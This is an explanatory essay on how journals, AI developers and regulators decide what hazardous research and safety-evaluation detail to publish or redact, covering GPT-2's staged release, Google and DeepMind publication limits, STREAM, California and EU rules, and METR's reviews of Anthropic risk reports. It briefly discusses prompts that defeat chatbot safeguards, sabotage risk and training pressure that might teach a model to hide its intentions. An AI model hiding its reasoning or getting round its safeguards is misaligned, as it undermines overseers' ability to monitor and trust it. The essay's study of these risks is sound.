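In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. In it, Wittmann and colleagues from Microsoft and other organisations tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would recognise harmful proteins redesigned by AI. Anyone can read the paper, but the authors kept some of the data and code out of it and put them under a managed-access arrangement of the kind the H5N1 papers had lacked.

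The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, manages access to that material. Researchers who want it have to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. If IBBIS approves the request, the researchers must agree to conditions on how they use the material.

Outside scientists can therefore check the work, which they could not do with the botulinum sequence. The arrangement also avoids the choice between open publication and classification, because the authors agreed to it voluntarily and a private organisation runs it. Its safety depends on IBBIS judging applicants well and on approved users not sharing the material. It suits data and code that authors can separate from a paper better than an idea that readers can grasp from the abstract.

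Other publishers may need similar arrangements. At a WHO meeting on 30 September 2025, publishers and editors discussed how to handle research that someone could misuse. The meeting's report, *Governance of dual-use research*, concludes that they need better ways to manage sensitive data and code, more expertise in emerging fields and more consistent assessment methods. Participants still used different definitions of dual-use research.

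### Why reviews find so little

If the Nature group had refused all 28 papers it flagged, it would have stopped about four in every 10,000 submissions. Editors' preference for openness and the difficulty of publishing part of a paper may explain what happened to those 28, but not why the other 73,972 went unflagged. The main reasons review seldom changes a paper must therefore be what reviewers look for and how many hazardous papers they receive.

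Hazardous papers may be rare. Godbold and colleagues (2026) found only 15 papers describing experiments that met the US criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, among roughly 20,000 with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. The phrase covers much harmless biology, and a search for it misses dangerous papers that use other words. Still, the result suggests that even a perfect reviewer would find little to flag under those criteria.

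Rappert is more sceptical. After 2001 the US spent billions of dollars more on biodefence, much of it on civilian research of the kind most likely to raise concerns, yet reviewers flagged very little. He also cites a 2007 survey of life scientists in which nearly one in six said they had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Some had changed whom they worked with or how they communicated their results. Only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to respond.

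The survey is compatible with two explanations. Scientists may be dealing with hazards before they submit their papers, in which case journals should find very few. Or individual scientists may notice hazards that formal reviews overlook. Rappert leans towards the second, but the survey can't show which is right.

### Rappert's argument about the criteria

Rappert argues that the usual way of reviewing research makes reviewers unlikely to find anything of concern. Reviewers usually assess one paper at a time, and most papers add only a little to what scientists already know. Authors can therefore often point to earlier work that suggested the same danger. The mousepox researchers argued that other work, both before and after their paper, also showed how to make viruses more lethal but attracted much less attention. If reviewers compare each paper only with the one before it, they may approve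 every step in a series that adds up to a serious hazard.

The newest experiments are often the most expensive and difficult, so a reviewer may reasonably doubt that a terrorist group could repeat them and conclude that the risk is low. Rappert thinks reviewers give too little attention to techniques that are becoming widely accessible, even though more people could misuse them.

Reviewers who notice a possible hazard still have to estimate how likely it is that someone will use the paper, without knowing who, for what purpose or when. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes this as a problem of uncertainty. Editors can describe the outcome they want to prevent but cannot say how likely it is.

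Rappert argues that editors and reviewers generally assume that research will bring benefits and expect anyone who wants a restriction to demonstrate the harm. If nobody can estimate the benefits or the harm well, this assumption largely decides the outcome. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour publication. Rappert points out that after the attacks of 2001, governments took sweeping security measures against events they considered unlikely but potentially catastrophic, and journals could have responded to uncertain research hazards just as strictly.

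This is a good explanation of how reviewers could miss hazards, but it doesn't show that they have missed many. Rappert doesn't identify a set of dangerous papers that journals wrongly approved. He also reports that the head of the US institute that distributed much of the biodefence money knew of no research that officials had later judged improperly funded or published. That is weak reassurance if officials reviewed past research using the same criteria that he criticises.

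Imperiale and Casadevall, two former NSABB members, share some of his doubts about the criteria. They conclude in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the concept of dual use had failed to make clear which research needed more scrutiny.

### Openness and timing

Editors' commitment to openness matters more once somebody has raised a concern. In 2005 the US health department asked *PNAS* not to publish a study of how terrorists could poison the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. *PNAS* published it anyway, arguing in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open scientific inquiry makes people safer.

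That argument has some force, because dairies and regulators can't fix a weakness they don't know about. But the authors could have told them privately first, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in a company's software. An editor who believes in openness can delay a paper and still publish it.

Rappert finds little sign of an organised group pushing to restrict publication, even in the US, though some people imagine security officials trying to stop scientists from publishing. Some of the people most worried about controls on science worked in security themselves. An editor who publishes a possibly hazardous paper may therefore face less opposition than one who refuses it.

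Journals also see the work very late. The controversial 1918 influenza papers, published in 2005, followed a long series of funded and published studies. Officials could have asked much earlier whether they wanted to support that line of research. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the experiment is over, and an editor can only influence who learns about it. Before the experiment, a funder can choose another project or ask the researchers to use a safer method.

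This limits what journals can achieve, but they can still catch an unexpected result or a hazard in privately funded work that no government agency has checked. Authors and a journal can also withhold a specific detail even after the experiment is over, as they did in the botulinum case.

Journals could make their reviews easier to evaluate by publishing annual totals of the papers they flag, modify and refuse. Rappert criticised Resnik and colleagues for urging more journals to adopt dual-use policies without asking what the existing reviews had achieved. Resnik has since called for more transparency about how journals review this research. The totals would give malicious readers very little help, because journals could publish them without naming any papers or explaining what they removed.

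## How do AI developers decide which research to publish?

AI companies often review their papers before submitting them to a journal or preprint server. They hold papers back to prevent misuse, but also to protect trade secrets, avoid legal trouble and preserve their reputation. Outsiders seldom learn why a company held back a particular paper. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies, found that companies rarely published details of their reviews. Most of what has become public since then concerns disputes that staff described to journalists.

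### Four reasons to hold a paper back

All four reasons can apply to the same paper. In the earlier example, a team found an automated way to make chatbots ignore their safety training. The working prompts could help someone misuse a chatbot. A description of how the company trained its own model could help a competitor. If the prompts make the chatbot recite copyrighted books, the company's lawyers may worry about a lawsuit. A table showing that the company's chatbot fails more often than its rivals' would embarrass the company. A manager could cut all of this, and readers of the published paper would not know why anything was missing.

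Only the prompts call for hazard review. They would be dangerous no matter who published them, and other companies would also want them kept private, while only the company ranked last in the table would worry about the table. The danger justifies removing the prompts but not the rest of the paper. A company that cites the prompts as grounds for withholding the whole paper probably has another reason, unless the method is dangerous even without examples.

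Partnership on AI acknowledges that companies can have legitimate safety reasons for withholding data or code, but finds these hard to distinguish from efforts to protect valuable technology. Commercial and safety concerns can also overlap. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, a person with knowledge of AI companies' past dealings with outside evaluators said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what someone needs to judge a model's risk.

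### GPT-2 and its nine-month delay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company then released the larger versions in order of size. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest, released in November, had about 1.5 billion.

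OpenAI wanted to study each version before releasing the next and to give other people time to prepare. It signed agreements with four outside research groups. A group at Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The other two worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text. In August, just after releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that misuse of that version or a partner's findings could still change its plans for the largest one.

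The partners did find some cause for concern. The Middlebury group showed that someone could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But the Cornell group found that text from the largest version was only slightly more credible than text from the next largest. People gave it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the largest version, since a model that was almost as convincing was already public. Unusually for an argument that a release would add little hazard, this one was backed by a measurement.

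OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the largest version. Its staff had been monitoring public websites and forums, where they found people discussing spam and phishing but nobody writing code for either. The people discussing misuse seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of the first announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created a small attention hazard. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had released its own language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

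This monitoring could not show whether the delay was necessary. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and the most skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are the least likely to make plans on a public forum. For much of the nine months, outsiders also had no access to the versions that worried OpenAI most. If the company saw no misuse, that could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that the delay worked, or that misuse went unnoticed.

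By the end of the staged release, withholding GPT-2 could not have prevented much. Other developers had released larger models since August, and students at two universities had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Its policy director, Jack Clark, argued that researchers would need a stock of such examples to handle high-stakes work later.

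Later staged releases exposed other weaknesses. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how, in 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. Outside testers chosen by a company may also worry about losing access if they report unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early.

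### Google's "sensitive topics"

OpenAI publicly explained why it withheld a model, but outsiders learned of changes to Google's papers from staff who spoke to journalists. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had added a round of review for "sensitive topics" that year. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on these topics. Its standard review already checked papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

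The dozens of sensitive topics included facial analysis, location data, China, Iran, religion, insurance, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. A few are obviously connected to misuse. Facial analysis, for example, can help with surveillance. But it is hard to see how a paper could be dangerous just because it was about insurance. According to an internal page, even projects that seemed inoffensive could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

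Dave and Dastin found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. One was about systems that recommend videos and other content. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google's products. In the second paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate.

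The third paper came closest to posing a misuse hazard. Its authors had shown that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Someone might use this finding to extract private information. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, Google published the paper with the finding intact, but the authors had removed a discussion of how such disclosures could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. That warning would have been useful to regulators and to people whose data was in the training material, and removing it did nothing to hinder a malicious reader.

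Google also told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, not to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. According to AI News (2021), Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, said that she had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although the internal review needed two weeks. He also complained that the paper dwelt on potential harms and ignored efforts to address them. An ordinary peer reviewer might have raised this second objection, but would have asked for a revision. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned the order, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

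Dave and Dastin describe no formal appeal. Authors could argue with the reviewers, as evidently happened with the third paper, but the reviewers worked for the company whose products the paper discussed. Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

In February 2021, Google finished an internal investigation of Gebru's departure. It declined to disclose the findings but promised to streamline its process for publishing research, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reported that the company had updated the process "to increase consistency and transparency", a phrase that doesn't specify who makes the decision or how a researcher can challenge it.

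Google has been more specific about products. In 2021 a council of senior executives let research on large language models continue "cautiously", but ruled that nobody should launch one without a full review. Google (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves the release of new models. A launch review can stop a dangerous product, but a paper about the same technology may appear long before the product launches, or even if it never does.

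### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It cited seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. Two people said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind barred other papers altogether, including some with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

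One researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper today. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design. The paper proved very valuable to Google's competitors, but it contained nothing that someone could directly use to do harm. Google would have had a good commercial reason to withhold it, but little reason to do so to prevent misuse.

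A six-month delay could still happen to reduce misuse, if someone used the time to build a defence. But an embargo designed to protect a commercial lead will delay the wrong papers for preventing misuse. DeepMind might hold back a harmless trick for training models more cheaply but approve the publication of prompts that defeat chatbots' safeguards, because competitors would gain little from the prompts.

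Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Concern for Google's reputation would explain withholding the work on its own models. Withholding the OpenAI work is more puzzling, since publication would have embarrassed a competitor. Publishing a working attack on OpenAI's models would have created a misuse hazard, but DeepMind may also have wanted to avoid looking hostile.

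*Shifting Tides*, Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the newspaper's report, includes DeepMind's reply. DeepMind emphasised telling researchers early what they could publish, and responsible disclosure, which means giving the owner of a vulnerable system time to fix it before publication. Under that practice, a paper on a flaw in a rival's model would be delayed but still published. If DeepMind permanently blocked such a paper about an OpenAI model, concern about misuse is unlikely to be the only reason, unless OpenAI could not fix the flaw.

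Secrecy can harm both the company and other researchers. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that companies were keeping private some research they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas. In August, researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, suggested that the stricter rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. Fortune (2026) reports their finding that a quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic. The timing is consistent with Zeki's explanation, but people also change jobs for money, colleagues or other reasons.

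### Economic research at OpenAI

Late in 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economists, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, he had concluded that high-quality research was difficult to publish and that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

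OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover the uses, benefits and social effects of AI. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, urged the company to act as a leader and take responsibility for outcomes. A company could expand its economic research and still hold back unwelcome results, so the reply does not settle the matter. The accusation is not firmly established either. Wired relied on four sources, according to Landymore in *Closed Book*. People who leave a company in frustration may also see its motives in the worst light.

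If the accusation is true, OpenAI withheld the research to protect its reputation. An estimate of how many jobs AI could replace would not help anyone attack a person or a computer system. It might alarm the public and politicians, but they would need it to prepare for job losses.

OpenAI had seen earlier disagreements about publishing. Fortune (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, a main contributor to the GPT-2 report, was among those there who faced problems over research they wanted to publish. It also reports that chief executive Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Altman's complaint could easily have made employees more cautious about what they wrote, although it was not a form of internal review.

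### The Partnership on AI's advice

Partnership on AI published six recommendations in May 2021, with GPT-2 and the NeurIPS impact statements as recent examples. The first four concern people who do or manage research:

1. Researchers should state in their papers what the work contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it used.
2. They should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
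3. Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project.
4. They should commend staff who identify possible harms.

Under the other two, conferences and journals would assess how well authors discuss consequences, and would also set up a separate review for risky papers. Some of this directly helps hazard review. For example, knowing how much computing power a project used helps a reviewer estimate who could afford to repeat it. The white paper also recommends that authors focus on what their own work makes newly possible, and cite other papers for risks that the whole field shares.

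OpenAI had done much of this with GPT-2 two years earlier. It published its reasons for delaying the release, its research on risks and a template of the agreement it used with partners. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted problems such as the long negotiations over each agreement.

Like the third recommendation, Google's sensitive-topics review called for researchers to consult others before they started work. But Google's researchers had to consult lawyers and public relations staff, whereas Partnership on AI suggested social scientists, ethics specialists and people the technology might affect. Google also intervened late in some projects, as when the manager who wanted a positive tone wrote shortly before publication.

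The fourth recommendation, that managers praise people who point out harms, has fared worst. Partnership on AI made it because researchers may otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing funding or having a paper rejected. When Google researchers described the harms of recommendation systems in a draft paper, the company asked them to sound more positive. If Wired's sources are right, OpenAI's economists received much the same message. However, these are only the cases that reached the press, which rarely reports on managers who thank employees for spotting a danger.

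Partnership on AI also suggested that authors disclose any edits their company had made, though it wasn't sure how anyone would enforce this. With such a disclosure, readers of the recommendation paper would have known that Google had influenced its conclusions. Similarly, OpenAI told Reuters in October 2026 that outside evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions to their reports.

### What outsiders cannot count

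To measure how well a company's review works, an outsider would need to know how many papers it examined, how many it stopped or changed, and why. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had more than 1,000 projects in the previous year. Reuters identified at least three altered papers, but the rate of alteration can't be calculated because the total number of altered papers is unknown. None of the three reported changes was meant to prevent misuse, so they can't be used to judge how many hazards the reviewers caught.

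Papers that a company mistakenly published are slightly easier to study than papers it mistakenly blocked, because outside experts can read the published ones. As with bioRxiv, though, they cannot tell whether the reviewers overlooked a danger or accepted it. They cannot see the blocked papers at all. Some researchers probably also abandon a topic as soon as they learn that it needs special approval, which leaves no paper to count.

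Press reports are also a biased sample. When a company tones down a paper to protect its image, the scientist has reason to complain and the press has reason to report it. A scientist has less reason to complain if the company stops a paper because it describes a dangerous attack, and a responsible person would avoid drawing attention to the attack. Companies may therefore stop papers over the risk of misuse much more often than the published cases suggest.

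Employment contracts can discourage staff from talking at all. *Google сплашва служителите си*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, relays a Washington Post report that many DeepMind staff in London had to sign a broad agreement not to disparage the company as a condition of their employment. Staff were unsure whether Google would or legally could enforce it, but one said its purpose was to intimidate people.

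### Why review inside the company still matters

A company's reviewers can act before anyone outside the company has a copy of the paper, and sometimes early enough to change an experiment. They can also question the authors every day for weeks, whereas a volunteer ethics reviewer may have five papers to read in two weeks.

Internal reviewers also know more about the system than outside reviewers do. If the chatbot team claims that its prompts no longer work on the latest model, a colleague can test them. The authors can explain the worst possible misuse to internal reviewers in full, without creating the attention hazard that a frank public impact statement might. A company that owns the model can also release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, while a journal can only publish the paper, cut parts of it or reject it.

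A developer can understand its own system without knowing who might attack it. OpenAI went to the Middlebury group for expertise on extremists, and concluded that it could not devote significant resources to countering state-sponsored groups. It also knew little about other laboratories' work. Before it announced GPT-2, it was unsure whether or how soon they would produce something similar, and later it could find out little about how attempts to replicate the model were going. Without that information, even OpenAI's own experts could only guess how much difference a delay would make.

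## Who checks what developers leave out of safety reports?

Developers mostly check their own omissions. Under the EU's code of practice, a regulator receives the full reports, and one outside organisation, METR, has read the unredacted text of a few reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found the redactions in those reports justified, but its reviews did not cover biological or chemical weapons, where a published detail could do the most harm.

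A company can quietly shelve a research paper more easily than a safety report, because customers and governments expect a safety report when a new model comes out. These reports, also called model reports or system cards, include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Readers need to know how the company ran the test to judge the result, but the method may include questions about dangerous work, the model's correct answers, and the prompts that produced those answers.

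### A made-up biology evaluation

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can work out why virology experiments fail. Its internal record contains five elements.

| Element | Internal record |
|---|---|
| Score | 66% of answers correct, with safeguards switched off |
| Number of tasks | 50 questions |
| Human baseline | Ten virologists averaged 58% |
| Sample questions | Three questions, each with the model's best answer |
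| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | The prompts, tools and number of attempts |

Publishing the score adds very little to public knowledge. A malicious reader could learn from it that the model may be worth trying, which is a small attention hazard, but anyone can find that out by using the model. Without the score, readers have only the company's word that the risk is low. They also need to know whether the safeguards were off, because a low score with them on might only mean that the model refused to answer, and someone who got round them could do much better.

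The number of questions is no use to an attacker, but it affects how readers should interpret the score. With 50 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the model's score of 66 per cent runs from about 53 to 79 per cent. The virologists' 58 per cent falls inside that range, so the model may be no better than they are. With 500 questions, the interval would be about 62 to 70 per cent, and the model would look clearly better, if the virologists' average is treated as exact.

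The human baseline is nearly as safe to publish. Without it, a reader can't tell whether 66 per cent is worse than a student would do or better than a professor. The reader also needs to know who the virologists were and how hard they tried. If they rushed through the test in an hour, their average would be too low and the model would look more dangerous than it is. Only a breakdown by topic might be worth withholding, since it would show an attacker where the model is most helpful.

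The sample questions are a data hazard. A question can reveal which step experts find difficult, and a good answer may explain how to get past it. If both come from a textbook, publishing them adds almost no hazard, but then the test probably isn't measuring anything worrying either. Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the model recalled simple facts or solved hard problems. The company could black out the organism, the technique and most of the answer, and still show the question's form and its difficulty relative to the other questions, but readers would have to trust that the hidden part was relevant to a weapon. The company also has a reason to withhold harmless questions, because later models may be trained on published questions, which would spoil the test.

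Elicitation is the hardest element to handle. If the testers typed in each question once and recorded the answer, the model may be able to score far above 66 per cent. If they spent weeks improving the prompts, gave the model a web search tool and kept the best of five attempts, the score is probably closer to its limit. Readers need to know which of these happened. But if the testers used prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, publishing them would help anyone with access to the model get around those safeguards, on many subjects besides virology. The company can describe the effort (people, hours, tools, attempts) and withhold the prompts. Outsiders then can't repeat the test, but they can judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

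Nearly all the hazard in this evaluation is in the sample questions and part of the elicitation method. A company that leaves out the number of questions or the human baseline can't plausibly cite the risk of misuse as the reason.

### What STREAM asks for

Real reports often leave out such details, so in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

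| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is meant to measure, the scores that would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how grading worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and resources |
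| Performance | 3 | Typical or highest scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How humans did, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, any disagreements, and what they expect next |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no test has to meet all 28. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so the developer in the example would get no credit for the virologists' average if it appeared only in an earlier paper about the test.

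Under the standard, a developer can black out major parts of a sample question to remove hazardous detail, as long as readers can still see how complex the task was. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that omits the pathogen and the trait to modify. A note in the sample answer gives the length of the missing procedure, about 600 words, and another puts the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. The example gives readers a fair amount of information about the test but almost none about the biology.

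Second, a developer can leave out other sensitive information without losing credit if it gives the information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. The model report must confirm that the developer has done this and include a statement from the independent party. The developer can also leave methods for defeating safeguards out of the public report on similar terms. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), so the main change for them would be the public statement.

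This is a sensible compromise. In another of the invented examples, a company bases its conclusion partly on 12 threat scenarios it considers too hazardous to describe, and six US government biosecurity experts confirm its risk rating. Readers can't assess the scenarios, but they know that qualified people outside the company looked at the evidence.

The statement has limits because the developer can choose the independent party and can use this route to protect proprietary methods as well as hazardous ones. A good STREAM score therefore doesn't show that everything missing was dangerous. The standard also covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the developer described it honestly, although outside experts would then have enough information to notice the flaws.

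### Redaction rules in California and the EU

STREAM is voluntary, but since January 2026 a California law has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report with each new model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and any involvement of outside evaluators. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system card can serve this purpose.

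*California SB 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reasons for it allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

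The developer in the virology example could therefore remove its three sample questions and write that it had cut laboratory questions to protect public safety. It wouldn't have to name the organism. No official or outside reviewer would have to approve the cut or read the original, though the five-year rule means a later investigator would have the original to compare with the published version.

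The duty to explain applies only to redactions, and the law requires only summaries in the first place. If the developer never mentions the virologists in its draft, it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission. STREAM is more useful here because it lists what a report should contain, so readers can see what is missing.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a company give its model report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The Office's copy has no redactions unless national security law requires them. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

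The public may see much less, because companies publish a summary of the model report only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information, a broader category than California's "trade secrets", and material that would undermine their safety measures. The code doesn't require them to explain each removal.

Readers of a Californian report should know that something is missing and roughly why, but perhaps nobody outside the company has seen the missing material. In the EU, a regulator has the whole report, but the public may not know what the company took out. Combining the two approaches would work better than either alone, because the regulator could check the explanation that the public reads. A company that sells the same model in both places could already come close to this by giving the AI Office the unredacted version of its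 Californian report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared public and private versions of Anthropic's reports. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR both versions of a report on sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting on its own might contribute to a catastrophe, and asked it to comment publicly on the planned redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether anything left out affected METR's disagreements with the report.

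The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed from each other, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the missing text and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut.

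METR did ask Anthropic for one improvement, which was to publish a summary of the withheld information that had strongly influenced METR's view of how capable the models were. The final report states that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into training the newer model. The figure stayed private, but readers learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

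METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, and reading an unredacted report doesn't show that the report is right. METR did learn more by asking whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but after investigating further, it found that this might not have been true and revised parts of the report.

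METR was able to count the redactions for its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It found five. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it believed some of the information in one passage could safely be published.

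METR also checked the labels on the redacted passages. One of the four labelled "intellectual property" contained none, although METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. This could matter under the Californian law, which protects trade secrets but doesn't mention other commercial information. METR would have labelled the fifth passage "public safety and operational security", which suggests that it also concerned Anthropic's own defences. These corrections are small, but someone reading only the redacted report could not have made them.

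### Omissions without a black bar

A third review shows that a report with no marked redactions can still leave out much of its evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether AI could automate research. That section had no marked redactions to assess, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 employees. METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic should have left it out.

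Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 people surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. METR learned in private correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. It considered the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Checking only the redactions would have missed the error, because Anthropic had summarised the survey rather than redacting it.

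METR did not review the same Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and acknowledges that it lacks expertise in those fields. The sabotage reports did not cover the subject, and at least four of the five redactions in the 2026 sabotage report were commercial. METR's favourable verdicts are therefore good evidence about how Anthropic protects its business and its own systems, but weak evidence about whether companies withhold the right amount of biological information. Checking the virology example would require a reviewer who could estimate what the three sample questions add to the published literature.

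### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic gave METR access under a non-disclosure agreement and could check the reviews before publication. Anthropic changed nothing in the 2025 review. In the 2026 sabotage review, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, a power METR wants to remove in future. Anthropic evidently tolerated criticism, since the May review concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was also free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention.

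In a pilot project in early 2026, METR wrote its own risk report using private information from four developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could redact or anonymise its information, or withdraw without an announcement. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It describes the pilot as an improvement on earlier arrangements in which certain reports needed companies' approval, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

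OpenAI had a similar chance to cut material from METR's report on GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, listed some of the removed material, including details of the assurances METR had requested from OpenAI and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Publishing a list like this takes little effort and lets readers judge whether the missing material sounds important.

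In April 2026 Anthropic gave up some control over who reviews its Risk Reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that chooses some of the company's directors, can now request external reviews of the reports. Anthropic still proposes the reviewer, but the Trust must approve the choice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* had welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

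The Trust has so far made little use of its new power. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the Trust had not requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report and urges it to do so next time.

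## Do reviewers agree on what is hazardous?

Reviewers often disagree. At NeurIPS in 2021, separate committees flagged almost entirely different papers, although ethics reviewers agreed moderately well about papers that someone had already flagged. Both findings cover ethics problems of every kind. In a more direct study of misuse hazards, experienced biosecurity reviewers rated the risk of the same project, and their ratings covered most of the scale.

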